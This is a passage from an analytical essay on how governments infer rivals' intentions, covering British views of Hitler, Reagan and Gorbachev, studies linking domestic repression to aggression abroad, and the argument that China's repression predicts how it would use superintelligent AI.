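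Leaders and analysts differed more under Reagan. In the spring and summer of 1988, Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed competitive elections and an independent judiciary. Reagan had long believed that Marxist-Leninist governments wage war on their neighbors as readily as on their own people, so he took changes inside the Soviet Union as evidence about its foreign policy. He had also come to like Gorbachev over four summits. He was impressed when people he had privately named to Gorbachev began to get exit permits, although Gorbachev gave up very little by allowing this.

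American intelligence estimates kept describing Gorbachev's policies as tactical until mid-1989. An estimate published five days after the Berlin Wall fell still warned that the Warsaw Pact might attack Western Europe without provocation.

The archives show what leaders said had persuaded them, which may differ from what actually persuaded them. Reagan grew fond of Gorbachev in the same years that Gorbachev made his biggest concessions, so it is hard to tell how much the friendship mattered. The intelligence agencies may also have based their arguments on weapons partly because counting weapons was their job. In Britain the Foreign Office handled political intelligence, and Yarhi-Milo grants that this limits what the British case can show about the military's reasoning. All three cases involve Western democracies judging dictatorships, because the dictatorships' archives were not good enough.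 The cases are therefore little help in understanding how Beijing reads Washington.

Her findings still cast some doubt on Glaser's idea that states can reassure each other by choosing defensive weapons. She found that whether a rival's forces were offensive or defensive made little difference to how leaders judged its intentions. But Gorbachev announced the withdrawal of his assault troops only in the last weeks of Reagan's presidency, so her American cases were a weak test of his idea.

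### Britain and Nazi Germany

British officials had evidence of Hitler's aims from the beginning. In *Mein Kampf*, published in 1925 and 1926, he wrote that Germany needed land in the east, mainly at Russia's expense, and would first have to defeat France. In April 1933, three months after Hitler became chancellor, the British ambassador in Berlin, Sir Horace Rumbold, summarized the book in a dispatch to London. He warned that Germany would try to lull its opponents while it rearmed, so it could fight them one at a time.

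Readers had reasons to discount *Mein Kampf*. Hitler had begun it in prison after a failed coup, when he had little prospect of governing, and politicians often drop their early programs once they are in office. He encouraged this reading in 1936, when he told a French journalist that he would correct the book through his foreign policy, not by rewriting it. The book also proposed an alliance with Britain, so a reader in London could take it literally and still think that Britain was safe. British readers who didn't know German had only a heavily abridged translation until 1939.

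The repression was also public knowledge. In 1933 the Nazis banned all other parties and sent tens of thousands of opponents to camps, and in 1935 they stripped German Jews of citizenship. In November 1938 they burned synagogues across the country and arrested about 30,000 Jewish men. British consuls reported to London on the camps, but the government did not publish the reports until October 1939, after war had begun, because it had not wanted to embitter relations with Germany.

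Most ministers regarded all this as Germany's internal affair. They could also have argued that it revealed little about Hitler's foreign policy, since Stalin was killing far more of his own citizens in the 1930s and António Salazar ran a police state in Portugal that threatened none of its neighbors. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior civil servant at the Foreign Office, pointed to domestic evidence more closely tied to war: the daily stream of German speeches, broadcasts and teaching, and Hitler's efforts to militarize German society. By mid-1934 he had concluded that Hitler was determined to overturn the settlement in Eastern Europe soon.

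Other ministers and officials thought Hitler wanted only to undo the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors had imposed on Germany in 1919, and to bring Germans living outside the country into it. For five years, events were consistent with both theories. Germany left the League of Nations in 1933 and brought back conscription in 1935. In 1936 it sent troops into the Rhineland, a part of Germany that the treaty had demilitarized, and in March 1938 it annexed Austria. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, took the Rhineland as proof that Germany would not respect treaties. Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, did not change his view. A Germany that wanted only to escape the treaty might well have done all these things, so they were weak evidence of a plan to dominate Europe.

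Nevile Henderson, who became British ambassador to Berlin in 1937, proposed judging Germany's intentions by whether it kept its 1935 agreement to limit its navy to 35 percent of the size of Britain's. He wrote that if Germany went back on this agreement, its ultimate intentions would be certain, and that until then Britain had to trust it. This was a bad test because German shipyards needed years to reach the limit, so Hitler gave up almost nothing by accepting it. He renounced the agreement in April 1939, six weeks after his army had occupied Prague.

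Chamberlain, who had become prime minister in 1937, had a better test. In March 1938 he told colleagues that Hitler's policy was to bring Germans but not other nationalities into the Reich, so seizing all of Czechoslovakia could not be in line with it. Whether Hitler stopped at the German-speaking areas would therefore show whether his aims were limited. But Chamberlain could learn that they were unlimited only after Hitler had taken the whole country.

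In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the border region where about three million Germans lived, and Chamberlain flew to Germany three times to negotiate. After the first meeting he wrote to his sister that, despite the ruthlessness he thought he saw in Hitler's face, here was "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word." He told the cabinet that the crucial question was whether Hitler was telling the truth when he said he wanted racial unity and not the domination of Europe. That was the right question, but Hitler's statement could not help answer it, because he would have said the same thing either way.

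Some of Chamberlain's colleagues thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. On September 25 Lord Halifax, now foreign secretary, told the cabinet that Hitler had given Britain nothing and was dictating terms as if he had won a war without having to fight. Chamberlain called this change of view a "horrible blow." Five days later he signed the Munich agreement, which gave Hitler the Sudetenland, including Czechoslovakia's border fortifications.

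Over the winter of 1938–39, intelligence reports suggested that Hitler was considering an attack in the west. Halifax saw the same tendency in all of them, but Chamberlain preferred Henderson's more cheerful dispatches. On March 9, Henderson wrote that Hitler was as likely to keep his word as any other foreign statesman. German troops entered Prague six days later. Chamberlain then told the cabinet that nobody could rely on any assurance from the Nazi leaders, and by the end of the month Britain had promised to defend Poland.

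The British Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, judged German intentions mainly from the pace of German rearmament. They assumed that Hitler would not risk war until his forces were ready, and in April 1938 they estimated that those forces would not be ready before January 1942. The British military attaché in Berlin also based his forecast on German readiness, but he thought the German army would reach its peak much sooner. In November 1938 he predicted war for the autumn of 1939.

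Chamberlain had reasons to avoid war whatever Hitler wanted. The Chiefs of Staff had told him that Britain could not defend Czechoslovakia, and British rearmament was far from complete. He might have signed at Munich to gain time even if he had thought Hitler was probably lying. But his letters show that he believed Hitler, which suggests he was not just playing for time.

Vansittart was right about Hitler, but he had distrusted Germany before he had much evidence about the Nazis. In wartime broadcasts, he described aggression as a German habit going back centuries. Someone who thinks this way will give the same warning about every German government, so being right once is limited evidence of his good judgment. People can also apply the lesson of the 1930s too readily. As prime minister in 1956, Eden saw Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, who had nationalized the Suez Canal, as a new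 Mussolini. Britain invaded with France and Israel, and had to withdraw under American pressure.

### How a rising power justifies its claims

Stacie Goddard, a political scientist at Wellesley College, argues in *When Right Makes Might* (2018) that established powers judge a rising state partly by how it justifies its demands. They are more likely to accept its expansion if the state appeals to rules they already believe in. She compares American expansion around the time of the Monroe Doctrine, Prussia's seizure of Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark in 1864, Germany's expansion up to the Munich Agreement of 1938, and Japan's conquest of Manchuria in 1931. Other great powers accommodated the first three and condemned Japan.

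Hitler justified his claim to the Sudetenland by self-determination, a principle the victors of 1918 had used when they redrew the map of Europe. British ministers found this hard to answer. When Germany occupied Prague, Halifax said that Germany had used its shock tactics to dominate non-Germans for the first time. The Munich Agreement had probably changed the military balance more, since Czechoslovakia was almost defenseless without its fortified border, but the occupation of Prague showed that Hitler's justification was false.

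Four cases are too few to separate the effect of rhetoric from that of other factors, such as Britain's interest in trade with the Americas in the 1820s and its fear of German bombers in 1938. A state can also offer justifications whatever its intentions, so costly signaling theory implies that governments should ignore them.

Governments have one good reason to take a rival's stated principles seriously, which is that a state that bases its claims on a principle also shows others which of its actions would violate it. Hitler justified his claims as uniting Germans, so Chamberlain tested him by whether he would seek to rule other peoples. The test gave the right answer when Germany occupied Prague in March 1939. But an aggressor can first take everything the principle allows, with little resistance, and then abandon the principle.

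### Character and circumstance

Many international relations scholars think observers explain a rival's good and bad behavior differently. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis observed that statesmen tend to attribute another state's unwelcome acts to its own aims and its welcome acts to the pressure they themselves applied. Jonathan Mercer built a theory of reputation on a similar idea in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), arguing that observers attribute an adversary's hostile acts to its character and its friendly acts to its circumstances. He concluded that an adversary gets a reputation for resolve when it stands firm but rarely gets one for weakness when it backs down. He tested this on crises before the First World War, including the quarrel over Morocco that divided Crowe and Sanderson.

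John Foster Dulles, Dwight Eisenhower's secretary of state, is a well-known example. In 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles suggested that the men would go to work in industry, and told reporters that he would rather have them standing guard than making atomic bombs. The political scientist Ole Holsti studied Dulles's public statements and found that when Dulles thought the Soviets had become less hostile, he attributed the change to their weakness and did not think better of them.

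This habit need not be an error. Suppose that in any given year 30 percent of greedy states and 5 percent of security seekers attack a neighbor. An attack is then 6 times as likely from a greedy state as from a security seeker, while a year without an attack is about 0.74 times as likely. An observer who reasons perfectly will become much more suspicious after an attack and only slightly less suspicious after a peaceful year, so it would take about six peaceful years to cancel out one attack. She would look biased to anyone who thinks good and bad news should count equally. Circumstances may also be the right explanation, since a poor country that cuts its army may really be saving money.

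Suspicion of a rival becomes an error when nothing the rival does can count in its favor. If greedy states are more likely to attack than security seekers, they are also less likely to refrain. So an observer who becomes more suspicious after an attack must become at least a little less suspicious when none comes. If Dulles would have taken a Soviet buildup as a sign of hostility, he should have taken the cut as at least weak evidence against it.

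Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary until late 1987, is harder to judge. In 1990 he wrote that neither the INF Treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant Moscow had given up its long-term aggressive designs. If he was 99 percent sure in 1985 that the Soviet Union was expansionist, and gave the treaty, the withdrawal and the loss of Eastern Europe independent likelihood ratios of 0.4 each, he should still have been about 86 percent sure in 1990. What he wrote is consistent with that. But Yarhi-Milo thinks he treated the concessions as irrelevant and did not change his beliefs at all. She had to rely on his memoirs and interviews because his private papers were still classified. In 2002 he told an interviewer that Gorbachev was still a committed Communist.

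The habit can also work in a rival's favor. Henderson blamed much of Germany's behavior on the way France had treated it after 1918, and he attributed Hitler's promises to Hitler's character. Observers' explanations of a state's behavior seem to depend a good deal on what they already thought of that state.

### Who changes their mind

Experiments can test this more directly than archives, because the researcher can give everyone the same signal. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on how the American public responds to costly signals of reassurance. People who were already suspicious changed their views less than those who needed reassurance least, so the signals pushed the two groups further apart.

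An invented example shows the difference from ordinary learning. Suppose a dove puts the chance that a rival is greedy at 20 percent, and a hawk puts it at 60 percent. The rival makes a concession with a likelihood ratio of 0.4. If both accept that ratio, the dove's estimate falls to 9 percent and the hawk's to about 38, and the gap between them narrows from 40 points to 28. But if the hawk thinks almost any state would have made the concession and gives it a ratio of 0.9, his estimate falls only to 57 percent, and the gap widens to 48 points.

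Kertzer and colleagues attribute this pattern to motivated skepticism, the tendency to look harder for flaws in unwelcome information. The pattern alone does not prove that the hawks are biased, because a hawk may have good reasons for a ratio of 0.9. But it does show that a sender cannot judge how costly its signal will look just by adding up what it has given up.

The asymmetry between good and bad news also appears in experiments. In *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022), a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, people took other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but doubted the sincerity of friendly ones. Some of this asymmetry may be sensible, as the example of the peaceful years shows.

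The evidence suggests that officials and the public differ little in how well they reason. Kertzer reviewed 162 pairs of experimental treatments tested on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gap between the two groups. With Yarhi-Milo and Jonathan Renshon, he also tested how credible members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, found signals of resolve. The politicians' judgments depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. The study did not test signals of reassurance.

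Leaders seldom judge a rival alone, but consulting advisers may not improve their judgment. Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues compared groups with individuals in *Diplomacy by Committee* (October 2025). Groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve and changed it less in response to new information. In three earlier experiments, groups were as prone as individuals to dismiss an offer because an adversary had made it, and to assume that harm was deliberate.

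Tyler Jost, Kertzer and two others examined 2,685 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and estimated how hawkish each of 1,134 officials was. They found that the more a discussion was dominated by hawks, the more likely the president was to choose a confrontational policy, even after allowing for his own views. A foreign government trying to reassure Washington in those years would have had to persuade the president's advisers as well, some of whom it might never have met.

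## Whether repression at home predicts aggression abroad

Others have shared Reagan's view that governments willing to make war on their own people will make war on their neighbors. Burke-White (2004), an American legal scholar, called a state's human rights record since 1990 a "telling indicator" of its propensity for aggression, and argued that the United States could make itself safer by helping to improve other countries' records. According to *The challenge of human rights for peace research* (2017), human rights law treats the link between rights and peace as almost self-evident, while peace researchers consider it unsettled.

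Saddam Hussein gassed Kurdish villages in Iraq and invaded Iran and Kuwait, but such examples prove little, because many governments torture people and very few invade other countries. To predict aggression from repression, an observer has to know how much more often repressive states attack other countries than non-repressive states do, and preferably why.

### Why repression might carry abroad

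One explanation is that rulers carry their habits into foreign policy. Those who took power by force and kept it by jailing their opponents may also use force against foreign governments, since it has worked for them before, while rulers used to courts, elections and bargaining may look for a settlement. Researchers call this normative transfer. A weakness of this explanation is that foreign governments, unlike jailed opponents, usually have armies, so a ruler who is violent at home may still be careful with armed states.

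Other scholars look at who can stop a leader from going to war. In 1795 Immanuel Kant argued that citizens would hesitate to consent to a war that they would have to fight and pay for. A government that has closed the newspapers and filled the courts with its supporters has silenced the people who might object to a war. On this view, repression is a sign that checks on the leader are missing. It is an imperfect sign, because some dictators who imprison thousands of ordinary critics still answer to a small group of colleagues.

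Mark Haas, who took part in the reply to Rosato by Glaser and colleagues, offers a different explanation in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005). He argues that leaders feel threatened by states whose political principles are far from their own. They expect to clash with such states eventually, misread them more easily, and worry that a rival's success will encourage their own opponents at home. This ideological distance gives a democracy and a dictatorship reason to fear each other, but it does not imply that the dictatorship will attack first. It also suggests that two dictatorships with the same ideology will get on fairly well.

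Finally, rulers in trouble at home may start a conflict abroad to rally the public. Levy, in *Domestic Politics and War*, calls this the scapegoat hypothesis. The usual example is Argentina's military government, whose police broke up a large union protest on March 30, 1982, three days before its troops landed on the Falkland Islands. The officers had been planning the landing for months, so that protest did not cause it, though wider discontent may have. The hypothesis is a reason to worry about insecure rulers, but a ruler whose police have crushed all opposition has less need to distract the public.

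### Why it might not

Governments often repress people out of fear. *A social science of human rights* (Hafner-Burton, 2014) reviews the research and traces abuse mainly to conflict and weak political institutions. If this is right, repression is evidence that a government feels threatened by its own citizens, as many rulers do who want nothing from their neighbors.

A ruler who fears his own people may also be too busy to expand, and his army may be too weak. Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*, a set of reviews of a book on dictators and war, describe how rulers protect themselves against coups. They replace able officers with loyal ones, split the army into competing forces, stop neighboring units from talking to each other and allow little realistic training. These measures make an army worse at fighting foreigners, but they don't always prevent war.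 Saddam took many of them and still invaded two of his neighbors, and they help to explain why he fared so badly.

Repression and war could also go together because threatening neighbors cause both. Nam Kyu Kim (2016) sets out this argument in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, drawing on work by the political scientist Douglas Gibler. A state with a disputed border builds a large army and concentrates power to defend itself. The army makes it easier to suppress opponents at home, and the disputed border makes war more likely. A state that settles its borders can keep a smaller army and is more likely to become democratic. War can also make governments more repressive, particularly when they are losing. Repression is therefore weaker evidence of greed if the state has threatening neighbors.

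### Studies of human rights and conflict

Three statistical studies test the link directly, and they cover almost the same two decades.

Sobek, Abouharb and Ingram (2006), in *The Human Rights Peace*, compared all pairs of states from 1980 to 2001. They found that conflict was less likely between two states that both respected human rights, even after accounting for democracy and its effect on rights. Because the finding concerns pairs in which both states respect rights, it does not isolate how a single abusive government behaves.

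*Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes, 1980–2001* (Caprioli and Trumbore, 2006) scored states on ethnic discrimination, discrimination against women, and violations of personal integrity, such as torture and political killing. States with bad scores were more likely than others to become involved in militarized disputes (threats, displays or uses of force between states), especially violent ones. But a state can become involved in a dispute because another state attacks it. *Rogue states and territorial disputes* (2014) defined abusive states similarly but measured whether a state challenges other states' claims to territory, which is a better indicator of aggression. It found support for the view that abusive states do so more often.

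*Shared Human Rights Norms and Military Conflict* (Peterson and Graham, 2011) examines which pairs of states had conflicts between 1981 and 2001 in which one state initiated against the other. Pairs that both respected their citizens' physical safety were the most peaceful. Conflict was most likely where one state respected it and the other did not, and pairs of abusers fell in between. This pattern fits Haas's theory of ideological distance better than the idea that habits of violence simply carry over into foreign policy, which would make two abusers the most dangerous pair. A democracy and a dictatorship can each fairly conclude that they are at greater risk of conflict with each other than two democracies would be.

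Peterson and Graham, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *The Constructivist Peace* (2012), took this as a warning that creating an "outpost of democracy" in an authoritarian region might increase violence there. That is nearly the opposite of Burke-White's advice. Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who wrote the article, cautioned that the three studies use different and imperfect measures of human rights and that others should try to replicate them.

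Many human rights scores come from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. If American officials judged hostile governments more harshly than friendly ones, some of the association between repression and aggression would come from that bias. The three studies also overlap so much in years and countries that they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. All of them cover 1990, for example, when Iraq invaded Kuwait.

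### What the democratic peace implies about dictatorships

The evidence on democracy is older and much larger. In 1964 Dean Babst checked a list of 116 major wars between 1789 and 1941 and found none between two independent states with elected governments. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a Stanford review of the research, reports that later scholars have mostly confirmed the pattern but still disagree about its cause. Christopher Layne, for example, studied crises in which democracies nearly went to war with each other, such as the *Trent* affair between Britain and the United States in 1861. He found that power and national interest had held them back, and saw little sign of a norm against fighting fellow democracies.

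*Make Two Democracies and Call Me in the Morning* (Chiba and Gartzke, 2021) points out that democracy and peace may have common causes. According to Democracy Action Lab, Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated that a hidden common cause would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to account for the whole association between democracy and peace.

The democratic peace is a strong result about pairs of states. Suppose there are ten democracies and ten dictatorships. States of the same type never fight each other, and any democracy has a 2 percent chance of a war with any given dictatorship in a decade. The democratic peace then holds perfectly, yet the average dictatorship is in as many wars as the average democracy. The example does not specify which side starts them.

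Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali found that from 1816 to 1976 democracies were about as likely as other states to start or join disputes, though less likely to escalate them to war. They also found that democracies started conflicts with non-democracies. Stuart Bremer concluded in 1992 that democracies are more peaceful whoever they face. *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* repeated his analysis with newer data and found that this result depended on how he measured democracy.

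Work from 2021 by David Altman and two colleagues gives the index more support. They measured each pair of states by its average level of democracy and by the gap between the two states' levels. Inkstick's *Checking in on Democratic Peace, Part II* explains that this let them separate the effect of democratic institutions from the effect of being alike. Pairs with a higher average had less conflict, and being alike was not enough to secure peace. So if a country becomes more dictatorial while its neighbors stay the same, the risk of conflict between them probably rises. But the finding is about pairs, so a liberal neighbor might be the one that turns hostile.

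### Which dictatorships start conflicts

Jessica Weeks thought researchers had wrongly lumped all dictatorships together. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), she sorted them by whether other members of the regime can remove the leader and whether civilians or military officers are in charge.

| Type | Leader | Can colleagues remove him? | Example | Starts disputes, compared with democracies |
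|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian | Yes | Soviet Union under Khrushchev | No clear difference |
| Junta | Officer | Yes | Argentina in the early 1980s | More often |
| Boss | Civilian | No | Iraq under Saddam Hussein | More often |
| Strongman | Officer | No | Uganda under Idi Amin | More often |

Weeks explains the pattern partly by accountability. A leader whose colleagues can remove him for a failed war will avoid wars he might lose. Bosses and Strongmen were more likely to lose the wars they entered and to stay in power after losing. She also argues that such regimes tend to select ambitious and violent leaders, and that military officers see force as more useful than civilians do.

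In her results, dictatorships are more likely to start disputes when their leaders are less constrained by their own colleagues. People who infer aggression from repression tend to combine this with how harshly a regime treats everyone else, but a Machine, whose leader answers to his colleagues, can still be very repressive. Under Khrushchev, Soviet troops shot striking workers at Novocherkassk in 1962. The same government put nuclear missiles in Cuba that year, so a regime that is no more belligerent than a democracy can still take dangerous risks. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, partly because they were tired of his gambles, but this kind of accountability works only after a leader has taken the gamble.

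In the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, Alexander Downes argued that Weeks leaves out civilian governments that fear their own generals, such as Imperial Japan, Germany under the Kaiser, and Egypt before the Six-Day War of 1967. Such a government may be aggressive because its officers demand it or act without permission. Alex Weisiger suggested that something outside the theory, such as communist ideology, might explain her results. Dan Reiter noted that Weeks generally classes China since 1976 as a Machine, which would make it fairly unlikely to start dangerous disputes if its leader still has colleagues who can remove him.

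Like earlier researchers, Nam Kyu Kim found some evidence that military dictatorships start more disputes than dictatorships run by a civilian party. The difference disappeared when he accounted for which states had territorial rivalries with their neighbors. Military governments are more common in dangerous places, and that seems to be why they fight more. He also found that civilian dictators without constraints were the most belligerent rulers, which agrees with Weeks about accountability, and that monarchies were the most peaceful, though several of the monarchies that still govern treat their critics very harshly.

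### Rosato against Haas and Owen

Rosato argues that a state's intentions cannot be inferred from its domestic character. His International Security brief notes that Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War, namely Britain, France, Italy and the United States. He thinks nationalism is stronger than any ideology that states share, and that nationalist governments expect one another to be selfish. He also doubts that voters restrain leaders, who can use their access to secret information and their reputation for expertise to get the policy they want. He concludes that democracies are no more peaceful than other states.

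In a 1994 article, John Owen argued that liberals trust states they perceive as liberal, and that their institutions then stop leaders from attacking those states. On his account, Britain and the United States could fight in 1812, and the United States and Spain in 1898, because at least one side either did not see the other as liberal or had few liberal features itself. The same reasoning applies to the Kaiser's Germany, which most Americans saw as an autocracy by 1917.

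But hostility may shape perceptions. In 1995 the political scientist Ido Oren showed that eminent American scholars of the late nineteenth century, including the young Woodrow Wilson, had admired German government, and that Americans changed their view of it as relations got worse. If people reclassify a country once they dislike it, their seeing it as liberal is partly a result of good relations. To test Owen's theory fairly, researchers have to establish how two countries saw each other before the quarrel began.

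Haas's theory does better where a state's politics changed faster than its weapons. The Soviet Union still had an enormous arsenal in 1988, yet Reagan's opinion of it had improved greatly. In later work on the end of the Cold War, Haas attributed such shifts mainly to Gorbachev's domestic reforms. Those reforms were also a credible signal, since a party that meant to keep its monopoly on power would not have risked competitive elections. Rosato can point out that Reagan could also judge Soviet intentions by the withdrawal from Afghanistan and his friendship with Gorbachev.

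Both theories explain whom governments trust, and they could be correct even if much of the distrust were misplaced. A democracy that arms against every dictatorship gives dictatorships a reason to arm in return, and their disputes will show up in the statistics as conflicts between unlike regimes. Rosato's argument is strong for single states, since the evidence that democracies are generally more peaceful is weak. It is much weaker for pairs of democracies, which have hardly ever fought each other in two centuries. The First World War does not outweigh that record, especially since Germany's liberalism was disputable.

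### Repressive states that stayed at home

Some repressive governments have not been aggressive abroad. Burma's army seized power in 1962 and killed large numbers of protesters in 1988, but it invaded no other country. In 1979 Burma left the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states that had declined to join either side in the Cold War, because it considered the movement not neutral enough. Enver Hoxha's Albania, one of the most closed dictatorships in Europe, built well over 100,000 concrete bunkers for defense. Turkmenistan, which tolerates no opposition, persuaded the United Nations to recognize its permanent neutrality in 1995.

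These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because none of the three could have conquered much. Burma, for example, borders China and India. A government too weak to attack will stay at home whether or not it wants to expand.

Brazil is a better test. Its military ruled from 1964 to 1985, and a national truth commission later counted 434 people whom the state had killed or made to disappear. Brazil was far stronger than most of its neighbors but took no territory from any of them. It helped the plotters of a coup in Bolivia in 1971 and took part in Operation Condor, in which South American dictatorships hunted down each other's exiles. This was a kind of aggression, meant to secure friendly governments next door and deny the generals' opponents a safe place, but it was far from conquest. Argentina's generals killed many thousands more of their own citizens, came close to war with Chile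 in 1978 and invaded the Falklands in 1982. The comparison fits the idea that harsher governments are more dangerous abroad, but it rests on only two countries, and Argentina had much worse border disputes.

### Liberal states that conquered

In the nineteenth century, Britain had a free press, independent courts and an elected House of Commons. It also conquered much of India and fought two wars that opened Chinese ports to British trade, including the trade in opium. The Commons tried to check the government on March 3, 1857, when it voted 263 to 247 to condemn the government's attack on Canton. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, called an election, defended the war and won. Several of his leading critics lost their seats.

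The United States took roughly half of Mexico's territory in the 1840s and drove Native American nations off their land throughout the century. In 1899 the Senate approved the annexation of the Philippines with one vote more than it needed. Filipinos who had been fighting Spain for independence then fought the Americans, and as many as 200,000 civilians died, mostly from disease and hunger.

Standard lists of wars and militarized disputes between states leave out much of this because they count only conflicts between recognized members of the state system. They exclude Britain's war against the Zulus and America's war in the Philippines, which are classified separately. Studies that rely on these lists therefore undercount the aggression of liberal empires.

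An observer in the nineteenth century would have learned little about a great power's colonial plans from how it treated its own citizens, because both liberal and autocratic governments expanded wherever resistance was weak. France had a free press and let all men vote when it took Tunisia, Indochina and Madagascar in the 1880s and 1890s, and autocratic Russia was conquering Central Asia in roughly the same period. The United States and Britain do fit the index if they are judged by a stricter standard of liberalism. The United States held about 3.2 million people in slavery in 1850, and only about one man in five could vote in England before 1867, so on that standard both were repressive at home and aggressive abroad, as the index predicts.

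Political freedom at home may have helped end empires more than it kept countries from building them. The US Congress promised the Philippines independence in 1934, and the United States granted it in 1946. Portugal's dictatorship fought to keep its African colonies until its own military officers overthrew it in 1974. But the record is mixed, since democratic France fought long wars to keep Indochina and Algeria.

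### How strong the index is

The human rights studies report their main results as "more likely" or "less likely", which is compatible with a small effect. Conflict is also rare. In standard data on pairs of states since 1945, roughly one pair in 300 begins a new dispute in any year. Even if repression doubled that risk, nearly all repressive states would still be at peace with nearly all other states.

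Repression is common as well, which limits how much an observer can learn from it. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, classes about three countries in ten as "not free". Suppose these are the repressive states, and one state in five is greedy. If repressive states were twice as likely as others to be greedy, 31 percent of them would be greedy, against 15 percent of the rest. Learning that a state is repressive would then raise an observer's estimate from 20 percent to 31, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Even if repressive states were five times as likely to be greedy, only 45 percent of them would be. Extreme repression is rarer and could be stronger evidence, but having fewer cases also makes it harder to estimate how strong.

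The studies do not establish which of these figures is nearest the truth. The work on human rights supports a ratio above 1. Weeks's results suggest a ratio close to 1 for repressive governments whose leaders answer to civilian colleagues, and a noticeably higher one for those whose leaders answer to nobody. The largest and best-supported association, the peace between democracies, concerns pairs of states, so it cannot provide a ratio for a dictatorship on its own.

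None of these associations comes from a state with overwhelming power, since every government in the data had to consider neighbors, its victims' allies or, after 1945, nuclear weapons. If resistance holds repressive states back, the studies understate what such states would do without it. If fear drives both repression and war, a government with nothing to fear might do less of both. The nearest historical parallel is the colonial wars, in which great powers fought opponents who could barely resist them. In those wars, the difference between liberal and autocratic governments was small.

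## The argument from China's repression to its use of superintelligent AI

Some of the most influential people in AI infer from how the Chinese government treats its own citizens that it would treat other countries badly if it had superintelligent AI. General studies of repression and conflict only modestly support this inference, so the argument has to rest on facts specific to China or AI.

### The proponents' case

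Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made the argument in two essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he wrote that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that authoritarian states cannot overpower them or go on abusing their own people. He proposed that a coalition of democracies take a clear lead, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and share the benefits of AI with countries that support it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he ranked the actors he feared most by their access to AI, political power and history of repression, and put the Chinese Communist Party first, ahead of democracies that are competitive in AI. He argued that selling the party chips would help it build a totalitarian state "and possibly conquer us militarily."

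Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the argument more strongly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could bring complete military dominance. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP," he writes, and he allows that the party might behave responsibly abroad. But he lists reasons for fear, including the party's reverence for Mao Zedong, the camps for Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong, and police who call in families when a son or daughter protests overseas.

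Amodei and Aschenbrenner pass quickly from repression in China to what AI would make possible. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. China's government represses its citizens, and uses digital tools to do it.
2. It does this because it wants to control people, and not only because it fears losing power.
3. It wants to control foreigners too.
4. It would still want this after gaining superintelligent AI.
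5. Superintelligent AI would remove whatever holds it back now.

If all five premises are true, China would use a decisive strategic advantage to dominate other countries. Neither writer claims to be certain that it would, and even a small chance of world domination would be worth guarding against. But the size of that chance depends on how likely the premises are to be true, so they matter even to someone who only wants to be careful.

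In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Arjun Panickssery points out that people who want America to win the AI race fear different things. Some fear that China will overthrow Western governments. Others fear that a richer and more admired China will lead much of the world to copy its political system. A stronger China could also prevent the United States from overthrowing it, which is a loss only to people who would like to do so. The argument from repression concerns the first of these fears.

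Many advocates of this argument also have a commercial interest in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the race with China in newspaper ads, industry white papers and congressional hearings. Anthropic would benefit from export controls that hold back Chinese competitors. The argument could still be right, but agreement among AI executives is weak evidence for it.

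### Repression and its digital tools

In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities in Xinjiang may constitute crimes against humanity. It also reported intrusive surveillance, including biometric data collection. Beijing rejected the report and says the camps were vocational training centers. The journalist Geoffrey Cain told the US Senate that China's government was trying to spread the same surveillance capabilities around the world (Cain 2023). Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the AI competition between the United States and China, says the technology in Xinjiang allowed repression on a scale that human police alone could not achieve.

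The critics of the argument mostly accept that China is repressive. They dispute what follows from it.

### Control or fear

If the party represses people only because it is afraid of them, it might have little interest in controlling foreigners who cannot vote it out or march on its offices. The best evidence that it wants more than safety is that it controls people who pose no threat to it. In Xinjiang, it has restricted ordinary religious practice and moved children into boarding schools that teach in Mandarin. The region's birth rate fell by about half between 2017 and 2019, while the government was enforcing birth limits much more strictly. Elsewhere in China, since 2021 children may play online games for only about three hours a week. A commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites Xi Jinping's campaigns against video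 games and boy bands as signs that he wants to shape how people live. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what human minds can do, and USG is the US government.)

The evidence of fear is also strong. A 2013 party memo known as Document No. 9 listed constitutional democracy, civil society and a free press as dangers to the party. In a speech soon after he became leader, Xi dwelt on how quickly the Soviet party had collapsed and how few people had tried to save it. In 2011 the government published a larger budget for domestic security than for defense. The camps in Xinjiang followed a series of attacks, including a 2014 knife attack at the Kunming railway station that killed 31 people. A frightened government may control harmless people too, because it cannot tell in advance which clubs, faiths or fashions will turn into an opposition.

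The party probably has both motives. Observers cannot easily separate them because they have only seen the party when it had something to fear.

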